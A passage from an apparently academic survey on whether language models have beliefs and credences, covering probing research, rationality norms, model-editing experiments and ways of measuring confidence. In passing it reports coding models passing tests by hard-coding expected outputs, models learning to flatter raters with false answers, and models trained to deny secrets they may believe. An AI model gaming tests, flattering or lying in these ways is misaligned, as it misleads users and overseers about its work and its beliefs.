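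Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske think that a belief requires an internal state that represents what is believed and plays the right part in producing behaviour. The chess program may have states that represent the positions of the pieces, but it has none that represents the idea that it should bring its queen out early. A representationalist can therefore say that the program only plays as if it believed this.

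Representationalists can accept that a system has beliefs it does not store separately. Most people believe that 5,017 is larger than 12 without ever having considered it, because they can derive it from other things they know. The state that encodes a belief also doesn't have to be readable as a sentence. Chalmers distinguishes dispositional beliefs, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, from judgements made in the moment. He suggests that a neural network's weights would encode its dispositional beliefs, while its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing a text, would encode its current judgements. A model could thus have beliefs that nobody wrote into it, but a representationalist would need evidence about its internal states to conclude that it does.

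### The case for beliefs and desires

Lederman and Mahowald's main argument is about names. They start with a view they call bibliotechnism, which holds that a language model, like a library or a printing press, passes on meaning that people put into its training text and has no beliefs, desires or intentions of its own. They think this view can explain most of what models write, including new sentences, because models take their words from meaningful text and have learned to combine them intelligibly.

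New names are harder to explain. When Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to pick a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and list some facts, it wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the committee that oversaw the Reign of Terror, and died in the reaction that followed. The name appears to refer to Robespierre, but if nobody had called him that before, the name can't have inherited its reference from the training text. In a stronger version, the model draws a new picture with keyboard characters and names its parts.

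On a standard theory, a name gets its reference because someone intends to use it for a particular thing. Lederman and Mahowald consider whether a human could have supplied the intention:

- The people who rated the model's answers in training probably didn't, because a model without that training could produce names that seem just as meaningful.
- The developers needn't have, because they might have built the same model only to measure how probable sentences are.
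- The user needn't have either, since a random process could have generated the prompt.
- Readers are the most promising candidates. But if a reader's interpretation were enough, marks that the wind happened to leave in the sand could refer to Shakespeare.

They conclude that new names are some evidence that models have intentions, and hence that models have beliefs and desires as interpretationists understand them. They acknowledge that a critic could deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone. The critic seems to give up fairly little by denying this, since the critic can still accept their account of the rest of the model's text.

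Goldstein and Levinstein consider language models' internal representations and their dispositions to act separately. They survey theories of representation and find that language models do well on the main conditions. The models' activations carry information about the world, affect what the models write, and in some cases have a structure that matches what they represent. Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure about the dispositions to act. Coding agents, which are language models connected to tools for writing and running programs, can break a goal into steps, test the results and revise a failed plan. Beliefs and desires are a natural way to describe this behavior, but the user supplies the goal, each session typically starts without memories of earlier ones, and training may have produced a patchwork of tendencies instead of a unified set of goals.

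The most serious problem, in their view, is that small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change a model's behaviour. One reply is that each conversation produces a different agent with its own beliefs and desires. Another is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variation, and that the model sometimes asserts what it doesn't believe. The second reply may explain nothing, because almost anything a chatbot writes could count as an attempt to please, just as any behaviour maximises some utility function. It would be a real explanation if it predicted, for example, how a model's answers shift when the user reveals an opinion.

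In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) start from ordinary observations instead of a theory of belief. They argue that ChatGPT understands and answers questions, and that these abilities are so closely connected to the rest of a mind that we should conclude it has beliefs and desires too. They also warn against treating poor performance as evidence that there is no mind. Children make things up, give irrelevant answers and refuse to defend what they have said, but nobody doubts that they have beliefs. This warning is fair, and it applies to the chatbot's refusal of the ticket. Their starting point is more open to dispute, because a sceptic can accept that ChatGPT produces suitable replies but deny that it answers questions in any sense that implies belief.

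### The case against

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan argues in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because it only predicts sequences. Suppose we prompt a model with "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and it continues with "Neil Armstrong". In Shanahan's view, we have actually asked which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of a vast body of text.

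Inferring that a model has no beliefs because it predicts text looks like the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner warn against. Herrmann and Levinstein make a similar point by comparing training with evolution. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people can track what is true, at least in some areas. Tracking the truth could similarly help a model predict text. Cappelen and Dever compare this inference with the step from "Michael Jordan is a basketball player" to "Michael Jordan is just a basketball player". These replies show that predicting text doesn't rule out having beliefs, but not that any model has them. They also leave open whether a belief must aim at truth. Shanahan and colleagues suggest that a chatbot is better understood as playing a role.

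Another objection comes from the philosopher Grace Helton's claim that we can believe something only if we can change our minds about it. She reasons that believers ought to revise a belief given strong evidence against it, and that nobody is obliged to do what they can't. A model's weights don't change during a conversation, so it may seem unable to revise anything. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a model can still adapt to information in its context window. If they are right, Helton's argument could at most rule out lasting beliefs in the weights, not temporary ones in the activations.

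Other critics focus on reasons and intentions. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, observes that people converse for reasons. For example, we ask a question because we want to know something and believe the other person may be able to tell us. A suitable reply from a chatbot doesn't establish whether it replied for reasons of its own, since a recorded announcement can be suitable too.

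Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's words have literal meanings only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that models can't plausibly have such intentions. They conclude that the words lack literal meaning. Lederman and Mahowald make nearly the reverse argument, inferring an intention from the apparent meaning of a new name. Both arguments connect meaning with intention, so the dispute depends on whether a model can have intentions. An interpretationist will think it can if attributing intentions to it explains its behaviour well.

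Meaningless output would not prove that a model lacks beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that someone who recites French sentences without knowing any French still has beliefs. But meaningless output would be a serious problem for measuring a model's beliefs. If "60%" meant nothing when the chatbot wrote it, it could not be a report of the chatbot's credence in rain.

### Four conditions for a belief inside the network

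Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone will reveal stable beliefs in language models. Economists can pay people for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive the money and might not care about it. Researchers do have complete access to a model's internal states, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for one that marks sentences as true or false, or as more or less likely. They set four conditions, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

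- **Accuracy.** The state should mostly get things right on subjects where we expect the model to have true beliefs. True beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs so well.
- **Coherence.** A high value for "Paris is in France" should go with a low value for "Paris is not in France". Rephrasing a sentence should make little difference, and the state should also apply to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
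- **Uniformity.** Researchers should be able to read the state in the same way whether the sentence is about cities, numbers or people.
- **Use.** The model should rely on the state when working out what to write.

Researchers look for such states with probes. A probe is a small separate program that receives a model's activations, but not the text itself, and learns to predict some property of the text, such as whether a sentence is true. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes that distinguished true sentences from false ones with high accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the test sentences included no negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When they added negations to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which is about chance. The state the probes detected was accurate on the original sentences but not coherent,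 so it couldn't have been a general representation of truth.

A state can also be coherent without representing truth. Burns and colleagues (2022) trained a probe to find values that were consistent across a statement and its negation, without using labels for which statements were true. But these values might track what most Westerners believe, which can be consistent even when it is wrong. Researchers can at least test for coherence on questions whose answers nobody knows, such as whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd.

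Researchers can test for use by changing a state and observing how the model's output changes. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain, and it normally recommends the umbrella. If researchers alter its activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false, and the model then recommends the newspaper, the altered state was guiding its advice. Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran a simpler version of this experiment. They changed activations that seemed to encode truth and measured how the model's "true" and "false" answers changed. They also found that the pattern for truth could differ between positive and negative statements about cities, which is weak evidence against uniformity.

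Uniformity is the least convincing of the four as a condition on belief itself. Herrmann and Levinstein call it pragmatic, because its purpose is to make beliefs easier to find. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject would be hard to study, but it might still have beliefs.

### What probing had shown by 2026

The best-known evidence comes from a language model that Li and colleagues (2023) trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. By probing its activations, they could determine whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When they edited the activations to represent a different board, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. The model had therefore formed its own representation of the board and used it to predict moves. Later researchers found that the model may choose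 moves using many narrow rules, so its representation may be less orderly than it first seemed.

Shai and colleagues (2024) came closer to finding credences. They trained models on sequences produced by a process with hidden states, each of which makes some symbols more likely than others. The best way to predict the next symbol is to keep track of how probable each hidden state is, given the symbols so far. The models' activations encoded these probabilities. In 2025, researchers traced chains of internal steps in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When writing poetry, the model activated representations of possible rhyming words before it wrote the line that would end in one of them.

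These results make it hard to argue that language models have no internal representations, but they are less informative about belief. A board position or a rhyme can influence a model's output without the model having a general way of marking what is true. Goldstein and Levinstein still considered the evidence for such a marker unsettled in 2026.

More probing will help with some of the remaining questions. Interventions can show whether the model uses the information that a probe detects. It is harder to show that the probe detects truth rather than some property that correlates with it, because researchers need test sentences whose answers are already settled, and most settled truths are also widely accepted and easy to look up. The need for settled answers also excludes many of the subjects where we would most like to know what a model believes, such as the long-term effects of climate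 change.

No probe can settle the disagreement between theories of belief. Interpretationists don't require a belief to correspond to a particular internal state, so a failed search wouldn't convince them that the model had no beliefs. It wouldn't convince every representationalist either, since the researchers might have looked in the wrong place. If a probe did find a state that met all four conditions, interpretationists would still ask whether attributing beliefs helped to predict the model's behaviour.

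### The circularity worry

If a system must be rational to have beliefs, any evidence that a model is irrational seems to be evidence that it has no beliefs. Stone's *Why ChatGPT Doesn't Think* summarises an argument of this form by the philosophers Vincent Zhang and Daniel Stoljar. They argue that genuine thinking requires rational responses to evidence, and that systems like ChatGPT can't think because they don't respond this way. Someone could instead conclude from the same failures that ChatGPT does think, but badly.

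The worry is less serious if having beliefs requires only a fair amount of rationality. Lederman and Mahowald allow for some inconsistency, as long as attributing beliefs still explains enough of the model's behaviour. Suppose a chatbot receives 100 offers of rain tickets, half of them good value by its own stated probabilities, and makes the right choice 95 times. The hypothesis that it has beliefs about the weather and wants money explains those 95 choices, so the other five look like mistakes made by a system with beliefs. If it had been right only 50 times, we could have predicted its choices just as well by tossing a coin, and the mistakes would give us no reason to call it irrational. A score of 75 would be harder to classify. Interpretationism therefore allows a model with beliefs to be somewhat irrational, but doesn't set an exact limit.

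A charitable interpreter might still try to explain away the five mistakes by attributing an extra desire to the chatbot, which is sometimes reasonable. If all five offers used the word "bet", a dislike of betting would explain the refusals and predict more of them when the word appears again. But if the interpreter has to invent a new desire for each refusal, those desires predict nothing, and it is better to say that the chatbot made mistakes.

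Representationalists face a version of the problem when they measure beliefs. Suppose a probe measures a chatbot's credence as 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it won't. The chatbot may be incoherent, or the probe may be detecting something other than credence. If we count readings as credences only when they are coherent, we will always attribute the incoherence to the probe and never discover an incoherent chatbot.

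Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use suggests a way to resolve this. A chatbot that wanted money and had credences of 0.6 in both rain and no rain would pay 55 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains and another 55 cents for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't, losing 10 cents whatever the weather. Researchers could lower the value for rain inside the network and see whether the chatbot stops buying rain tickets, then restore it and do the same with the value for no rain and the dry-weather tickets. If both interventions work, the two values function as credences, and the incoherence is probably the chatbot's own. This test doesn't require the credences to add up to 1, but it does require the chatbot to choose fairly sensibly based on them. Otherwise the researchers wouldn't know which change in its choices to expect.

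## Do norms of rationality apply to a system trained to predict text?

Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs, however accurately it represents the world, so it cannot have incoherent ones. In their view, whether a state is a belief depends on its purpose, so a state could meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions and still not be a belief. They think further training can change this by giving the model's states a different purpose.

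### The aim of belief

Their argument starts from the familiar philosophical idea that belief aims at truth, meaning that a belief is correct only if it is true. Someone who believes that Lagos is the capital of Nigeria is mistaken, because the capital is Abuja. A novelist who imagines that Lagos is the capital, or a student who supposes it for an exercise, has made no mistake, because truth is not the standard of correctness for imagining or supposing.

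A state's standard of correctness depends on its function, meaning what it is supposed to do rather than what it happens to do. A clock that runs slow is wrong, because clocks are supposed to tell the time. A tap that happens to drip once a second isn't wrong when it slows down. The argument then runs as follows:

- A belief is a state that is supposed to be true.
- The internal states of a pre-trained model are supposed to help it reproduce the patterns in its training text.
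- A state can do this perfectly while misrepresenting the world.
- The model's states are therefore not beliefs, even when they are accurate.
- Norms of coherence apply to beliefs, so they don't apply to this model, which is arational.

Suppose most writers in a corpus claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. A pre-trained model that usually repeats this has learned what it was supposed to learn, and correcting this error would make it worse at predicting the corpus. By the same reasoning, the Othello model represented the board accurately but had no beliefs about it, because training adjusted that representation only to improve its move predictions.

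### Matching an inconsistent corpus

Text also contradicts itself. Suppose a corpus often contains the question "Is it the case that p?", and the answer is "yes" 70% of the time and "no" the rest. It also contains the question "Is it the case that not-p?", and here the answer is "yes" 50% of the time. Pre-training penalises a model by its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the answer is "yes" in a share q of cases and the model gives "yes" a probability of x, the average penalty is

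−q log x − (1 − q) log(1 − x).

This is lowest when x equals q. The best possible predictor therefore gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 after one question and 0.5 after the other. Read as credences in p and not-p, these add up to 1.2. The closest coherent pair is 0.6 and 0.4. The table scores both pairs as predictions of the corpus, using natural logarithms, and as credences, using the Brier score. Lower numbers are better.

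| Probability of "yes" to p and to not-p | Average log loss, both questions added | Brier score if p is true | Brier score if p is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 1.304 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 1.346 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

The coherent pair is closer to the truth whether or not p is true, but it predicts the text less well. A system whose only job is to match the text should keep the incoherent pair.

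A corpus can look like this even if no single writer is confused. If every writer answered both questions consistently, the two figures would add up to 100%. They can add up to 120% because different people answer each question, or because people tend to agree with whatever they are asked. Hofweber and colleagues contrast this with human learning. People may get conflicting evidence, but the world it comes from contains no contradictions, so contradictory beliefs must misrepresent that world somewhere.

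The contrast between text and world is less sharp than this suggests, because people correct textbooks, timetables and laboratory reports that turn out to be wrong, and the corrections leave traces in the text. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, calls an output answerable to a fact if a mismatch between them can affect what a system produces, accepts or withdraws. He argues that a model can inherit some answerability from the corrections that shaped its training text. The abstract for a University of Cambridge seminar, *Can Language Models Learn Truthfulness?*, proposes that models may also learn to group truthful text together by modelling a "truthful persona", a set of writers who tend to be truthful. Both ideas help explain why pre-trained models get so much right. But to predict text well, a model that had learned how truthful writers write would still have to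 set that aside when continuing a horoscope.

### How truth could become the aim

Hofweber and colleagues describe several ways in which a model's states could acquire the function of being true. Developers could post-train the model to give truthful answers. If internal states produce those answers, those states are supposed to be accurate too. Developers could also connect the model to the world through a camera, so that its states respond to what is in front of it. Or they could pre-train it on text selected for its truth.

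In the last case, training on true text isn't enough to give a model beliefs. One company might train a model on a collection of sentences because they are true, while another trains one on the same collection because the formatting is tidy. The two models could have identical weights. On the view of Hofweber and colleagues, the first model may have beliefs and the second does not, because only the first company meant its model to learn truths.

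A model that aims at truth should be coherent. Contradictory beliefs can't all be true, so a model that has them is failing by its own standard. The accuracy argument extends this to incoherent credences. If the model has a credence of 0.7 in a claim and 0.5 in its negation, moving to 0.6 and 0.4 would bring it closer to the truth whether or not the claim is true.

### Does post-training aim at truth?

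*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) supports the claim that post-training changes a model's function. It examines what causes the weights to change at each stage. In pre-training, they change based on how probable a word is after the preceding words, even if the most likely continuation makes no sense. When people rate a model's answers, training discourages inappropriate answers because they are inappropriate. A model trained this way can therefore acquire the function of giving appropriate answers, including true ones.

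But the same causal test gives a less favourable result when the rater can't check an answer. A rater who looks up Nigeria's capital in an atlas will give "Lagos" a low rating because it is false. If the question is about an obscure point of tax law, a confident false answer may get a high rating because it sounds right. If all the raters share a misconception, the true answer gets the low rating. In the last two cases, training rewards what raters believe or like. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback may connect a model only to what people believe to be true. Reynolds predicts that such feedback will make a model's answers fit the conversation better before it makes them more answerable to the facts. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, say nobody knows how far truth-oriented training gives a model beliefs of its own, rather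 than leaving it to simulate those of the people who wrote its training text.

One reply is that people's connection to the truth is imperfect too. Children learn from adults who are sometimes wrong, and we see only how things look. If an imperfect connection is enough for human belief, it may be enough for a model as well. This reply is fair, but it makes aiming at truth a matter of degree. A model could be trained for truth in geography and for approval in tax law, and it is unclear whether norms of rationality would then require its answers on the two subjects to be consistent with each other.

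Many recent models also learn from rewards for completing tasks. This training selects for success, and for truth only to the extent that success depends on it. A model rewarded for solving an arithmetic problem must give the correct answer, but it earns the same reward if false steps in its reasoning happen to lead to that answer. A coding model rewarded for passing tests can sometimes pass by writing the expected outputs into the program.

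*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) argues that we should often expect a system to track the truth as a means to some other end. For example, a model can hardly fix a program without representing what the program does. This supports the view that models trained on tasks have beliefs, but it also counts against the claim that pre-trained models have none, since tracking the truth can also help a model predict text.

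Hofweber and colleagues could answer that a belief must have the function of tracking the truth, and that doing so as a useful side effect isn't enough. The comparison between training and evolution makes this answer difficult to defend. We can say that our beliefs have the function of tracking the truth because that is how they help us survive, just as the heart has the function of pumping blood. But if part of a pre-trained model helps it predict text by tracking the truth, the same reasoning gives that part the same function. Whether pre-trained models are arational would then depend on what researchers find inside them, and wouldn't follow from how they were trained.

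The appeal to history is also controversial, because some philosophers think a thing's function depends on what it does now, whatever its origin. Hofweber and colleagues want to know whether models are rational partly so that people can explain and predict what they do. The two companies' models have identical weights and would give the same answers to every question, so knowing that only one of them had beliefs wouldn't improve anyone's predictions.

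### Responding to new evidence

Hofweber and colleagues think that if norms of coherence apply to a model, it should still be coherent after developers retrain or edit it. But they don't think conditionalisation and other norms for changing beliefs apply to current models, even those trained for truth, because they see no clear source of evidence for these models to learn from.

This is hard to reconcile with how people now use language models. Suppose a model estimates a 60% chance of rain, looks up a forecast that says 90%, and raises its estimate. Hofweber and colleagues say that people get evidence by perceiving the world or by learning from others in communication. Reading a published forecast seems to be a way of learning from others. People read forecasts too, and if a model's answers are supposed to be true, that should include the answer it gives after reading one, even if, as a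 sceptic could say, the forecast is just more text for the model to continue.

Reynolds gives the example of a model that writes a function, runs it, reads the error message and revises the code. He says that a system has "corrective control" when it can detect and repair new errors. This requires that evidence from a sufficiently independent source reach the system, that the error be traceable, and that the revision improve the result. Rereading its own answer may not give a model an independent check, because whatever caused the mistake may also cause the model to approve it. A failed test is usually better, since it comes from running the code. Reynolds attributes corrective control to the model together with its tools, records and checkers, so one could say that a model with a search engine is subject to norms of belief change while the same model on its own is not.

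Researchers already measure models against such norms. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues found that larger models update their probabilities more consistently with the theorem when given evidence in a prompt. *AGM-Bench* uses a theory named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, which covers what an agent accepts as true but not degrees of belief. The theory requires the agent to accept new information, remain consistent and change its beliefs no more than necessary. Across 2,400 synthetic scenarios, seven models usually accepted the information and remained consistent, but they changed more beliefs than necessary, including unrelated ones. After several successive revisions, they kept information they should have retracted and dropped beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect. Two models trained to reason,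 o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, handled single revisions better but got worse faster over a series of revisions.

These results suggest that the norms have something to assess, because the models changed their answers in response to new information, sometimes too much and sometimes too little. The results don't prove that the norms apply, since we can compare any system with a rule.

### Judging a model by its training objective

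We could also avoid the dispute about belief by judging a model on how well it predicts text, the task it was trained for. Log loss provides an exact standard for this. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the lowest expected penalty by giving each outcome its actual probability. The model that answers 0.7 and 0.5 is ideal by this standard. It is also coherent, because its probabilities are forecasts of what writers say after two different questions, and those needn't add up to 1. Only the probabilities of all the possible next tokens after the same question must add up to 1, and the last step of the network's calculation ensures that they do.

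McCoy and colleagues made an early case for this approach in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). They argued that we can best understand a language model's strengths and failures by considering the problem it was trained to solve. They therefore expected models to do better when the correct answer was likely text, even on tasks where likelihood should be irrelevant. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sequence of words, but only 13% of the time when it was an improbable one. A competent human decoder would apply the same rule to both. The bias makes sense for text prediction, though, because a predictor that is unsure how to decode a message is more likely to be right if it guesses something that people often write.

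This standard helps to explain errors that would look bizarre in a reasoner, and we can use it without deciding whether the model has beliefs. But it is a weak standard of rationality. A language model with a high log loss predicts text badly, but we don't call a weather model irrational for predicting rain badly. The standard also becomes less useful after post-training, when predicting the corpus is no longer the only objective. If raters reward flattery, a model that flatters them does well by the new objective, even if what it says is false.

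### Two standards for one model

Hofweber and colleagues think a post-trained model is subject to both standards because it has been through both kinds of training. It is supposed to match its training data, which is incoherent, and to be truthful, which requires coherence. If it has credences of 0.7 in p and 0.5 in not-p, that may be a failure of coherence or the result of learning correctly from an incoherent corpus.

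Matching the corpus probably would not excuse the model's incoherence. A woman whose parents taught her contradictory things about God has an explanation for her contradictory beliefs, but the beliefs are still incoherent. If truth has become the aim of the model's states, the corpus may similarly explain their incoherence without justifying it. Inconsistent answers are a more serious problem for anyone trying to measure the effect of truth-oriented training, because they could come from the data even if that training had some effect.

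In *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, Betz and Richardson simulated a society of writers, each with their own system of beliefs, to study how inconsistency arises. They trained language models on the simulated texts and found that the models aggregated the writers' judgements. Aggregation can produce contradictions even when every writer is consistent. Suppose one writer thinks a bridge is safe and cheap, another thinks it is safe but not cheap, and a third thinks it is cheap but not safe. Two of the three think it is safe and two think it is cheap, but only one thinks it is both. A model that always gave the majority answer would output that the bridge is safe, that it is cheap, and that it is not both. The underlying proportions of two thirds, two thirds and one third are consistent, and the contradiction appears only when the model turns them into yes-or-no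 answers.

Betz and Richardson found that training language models further on texts they had generated themselves gradually made their degrees of belief more coherent. This complicates an argument that derives coherence from the aim of truth, since a model can become more coherent without any new information about the world, and the beliefs it settles on could just as easily be false.

### Training on a controlled corpus

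Hofweber and colleagues suggest training a model on data whose consistency is known. If the data contained no contradictions, any contradictions in the model's beliefs would come from the model. Nobody can check an ordinary training corpus for contradictions, because it is huge and testing even simple logical statements for consistency can take an impractical amount of computation. Hase and colleagues therefore built an artificial corpus of 204 million tokens, using names and facts from the public database Wikidata.

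The corpus described 100,000 facts about a hypothetical world, such as where someone studied. Some facts made others more likely. For example, a person with a degree from a school of architecture was more likely to be an architect. For each fact, the researchers wrote ten plain sentences, at least six of which gave the correct answer. They also added sentences labelled true or false, including some with "and", "or" and "not". They then trained a small model with 83 million parameters, which memorised more than 90% of the facts.

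For comparison, they fitted a Bayesian model, which works mainly by counting, to the same corpus. Suppose there are three possible universities, and seven of ten sentences say that Arthur Green went to Yale. The Bayesian model starts with one imaginary observation of each university, so its probability for Yale is (7 + 1) ÷ (10 + 3), or about 0.62. It then averages over the universities to get the probability that he is an architect. If 60% of people from Yale are architects and 10% of people from the other two are, the result is 0.62 × 0.6 + 0.38 × 0.1, or about 0.41.

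The researchers then edited the language model by adjusting its weights in 40 small steps until it gave a new answer to one prompt. They gave the Bayesian model enough new observations to make that answer at least 95% likely. In one case, they changed where a woman called Grace Stone Coates had studied. In this world, the change made her more likely to be a politician than a Hollywood producer, but the edited language model still gave producer the higher probability. It now completed the original prompt with her new university, but it did not classify the sentence stating that she had studied there as true.

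The next table shows how often the language model's answer agreed with the Bayesian model's after edits that should have changed a related fact of this kind.

| Fact tested | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that the researchers edited | 90% | 100% |
| A related fact about the same subject | 97% | 1% |
| The same kind of fact about another subject | 91% | 90% |

The edits changed the sentence they targeted and did little damage elsewhere, but they had almost none of the consequences they should have had. It is less clear that this was a failure of rationality. Adjusting weights until a model completes one sentence differently is not like giving it evidence, and Hase and colleagues themselves doubt that a few more steps of training on text would activate any ability to revise beliefs. Their model was also very small, and a larger one might do better. Most importantly,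 it had been trained only to predict text, so by Hofweber and colleagues' argument it was arational and had no beliefs to revise.

The model was inconsistent even before the edits. The probability it gave to an answer differed by 0.40 on average from the probability it gave to "true" after a sentence stating that answer. The sum of its probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by 0.22 on average. The corpus could explain part of this second error, because plain statements were sometimes labelled wrongly but negated ones never were. If a correct statement was labelled true 70% of the time, a perfect predictor of the corpus would give "true" a probability of 0.7 after that statement and 0 after its negation. The average errors for "and" and "or" were 0.34 and 0.21, but those tests assumed the two statements were independent, which the laws of probability don't require.

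Hofweber and colleagues describe the outcome more favourably, writing that the model's probabilities appear to track the degree of incoherence in the training data and that this largely supports the view that rational norms are effective. The published experiment doesn't establish that the probabilities track incoherence, because it used one corpus and one method of adding noise, so it couldn't show how a model's incoherence changes when the data become more or less consistent. Even if a model did closely track the inconsistency of its data, that would be good evidence that it was matching the data, the standard that is supposed to conflict with coherence.

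Later work makes editing look even less reliable as a way to change a model's beliefs. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), edits succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with 96.8% in earlier reports. Many earlier tests had fed the model the correct answer piece by piece as it responded, which revealed the answer's content and length. Current methods also failed drastically after only 1,000 consecutive edits.

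An experiment to separate the two standards would need several corpora with different, known amounts of inconsistency. Researchers would train a model on each corpus, then post-train a copy of each model for truthfulness on some subjects and test it on others. If truth-oriented training makes a model more coherent in general, credences such as 0.7 and 0.5 should move towards a sum of 1 even on subjects the post-training didn't cover. If they moved only on the subjects it did cover, the model might only have learned new answers.

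## What could count as a language model's degree of belief?

Suppose a language model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 after the question "Will it rain in Oxford tomorrow?" The 0.7 is an estimate of how likely the token "yes" is to come next. This differs from a credence of 0.7 in rain, because a credence is about a proposition, which can be true or false, and "yes" on its own is neither. The token can also be likely for reasons unconnected with the weather. If the question appears in a play whose next speaker agrees with everything, a good predictor might give "yes" a probability of 0.99. Anyone who wants to attribute credences to a model therefore needs a rule for deriving credences in propositions from token probabilities.

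### The Minimal Assent Connection

Hofweber and colleagues propose a rule that they call the Minimal Assent Connection. It starts from the idea that the more strongly a model believes p, the more likely it should be to answer "yes" when someone asks whether p. The simplest version is

credence in p = probability of "yes" after "Is it the case that p?"

This is too low, because a model can also agree by writing "yeah", "indeed" or "I couldn't agree more". Researchers could force it to choose between "yes" and "no", but this would alter the prompt or the model, and the rule would no longer apply to any model as it stands. Hofweber and colleagues instead add up the probabilities of all the replies that express agreement:

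assent probability = sum of the probabilities of all assenting replies

The probability of a reply with several tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. The total is still too low to be a credence, because a model may avoid the question, for instance by replying that an AI can't discuss such matters. If it did this 90% of the time, its assent probability could never exceed 0.1, however sure it was. So they also add up the replies that express disagreement, and leave out everything else:

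credence in p = assent probability ÷ (assent probability + dissent probability)

Here is the calculation for a proposition and its negation:

| Question | Assent | Dissent | Evasion | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it the case that p? | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75 |
| Is it the case that not-p? | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 ÷ 0.80 = 0.375 |

The credences add up to more than 1, and are the same pair that led to a loss in the Dutch book example. The definition allows this because it applies to each question separately. A coherent model would agree with not-p as often as it disagreed with p, but this one agrees with not-p with probability 0.30 and disagrees with p with probability 0.20. Hofweber and colleagues regard such a match as a requirement of rationality, not as part of having credences. This seems right, since if the definition forced the two credences to add up to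 1, we couldn't test whether a model met that requirement.

The rule covers only what they call revealed belief, the belief that shows in a model's answers. If a developer trained a model to deny a company secret, the formula would assign the model a low credence in something it might firmly believe. To show that the model was lying, we would need another way to find out what it believes, perhaps by probing its internals. The formula also produces a number for a pre-trained model, which has no beliefs according to Hofweber and colleagues. It therefore gives the credences a model would have if it had any, but can't establish whether it does.

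### Three ways to measure confidence

Keeling and Street sort the usual methods into three groups, with the example of whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*.

- **Stated confidence.** Researchers ask the model how confident it is that Fincher directed the film. If it writes "75%", they record a credence of 0.75.
- **Agreement across repeated samples.** They ask who directed the film 100 times. If the model names Fincher 95 times, they record about 0.95. If it names Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, they record about 0.4.
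- **Output probabilities.** They ask whether the claim is true or false and read off the probability that the network gives to "true".

Keeling and Street object to using stated confidence as a measure of credence because the number is drawn at random. A model that writes "75%" might have written "90%" if the program had drawn another token, so even a model with a credence would report it correctly only by chance. This objection seems weaker than they suggest, since a noisy measurement can still be informative, and they accept that 100 reports clustered around 95% might be.

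More worryingly, the cluster might have nothing to do with a credence, because a model could have learned how confident a knowledgeable person usually sounds on the subject. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) warns that a stated number may reflect training patterns, the wording of the prompt or the fluency of the reasoning before it. However, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that one stated probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance of a belief inferred from many answers in the best models, but much less in weak ones.

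Keeling and Street's objection to output probabilities starts from the fact that they are probabilities of tokens, not propositions. They consider the same formula as the Minimal Assent Connection, under the name "normalised bridge principle", and reject it because it leaves out replies such as "probably", "unlikely" and "unsure". If "yes" counts because of what it means, "probably" should count as well. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 70% and "probably" has 12%. These percentages measure how likely each word is, but the words also express different degrees of confidence, and there is no obvious way to combine the two.

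Hofweber and colleagues deliberately exclude phrases like "I am quite sure" when they determine a model's credence. A model should write "I am certain" only if its credence is high, and we couldn't check whether it follows this rule if the phrase had helped determine the credence. That is a good reason to exclude such phrases, but doing so causes a problem when most replies hedge. If a model answers "probably" 96% of the time, "yes" 3% and "no" 1%, it gets a credence of 0.75 based only on the 4% of replies that don't hedge. *Pander Score* (2026) instead uses a second language model to estimate the credence that the whole reply expresses to a reasonable reader. This method can handle "probably", but it measures the impression a reply gives, which a model can manipulate by lying.

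A model may also give "yes" different probabilities after two wordings of the same question, such as "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight ..." Researchers who infer a credence from one wording therefore need a reason to prefer it. They could instead average over many wordings, but Keeling and Street reply that researchers would then have to explain why the average should reveal a credence.

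### The temperature problem

Agreement across samples depends on how the program draws them. A network first computes a score, called a logit, for every token. If x is a token's logit and T is the temperature, the token's probability is

e^(x/T) ÷ the sum of e^(x/T) over all tokens.

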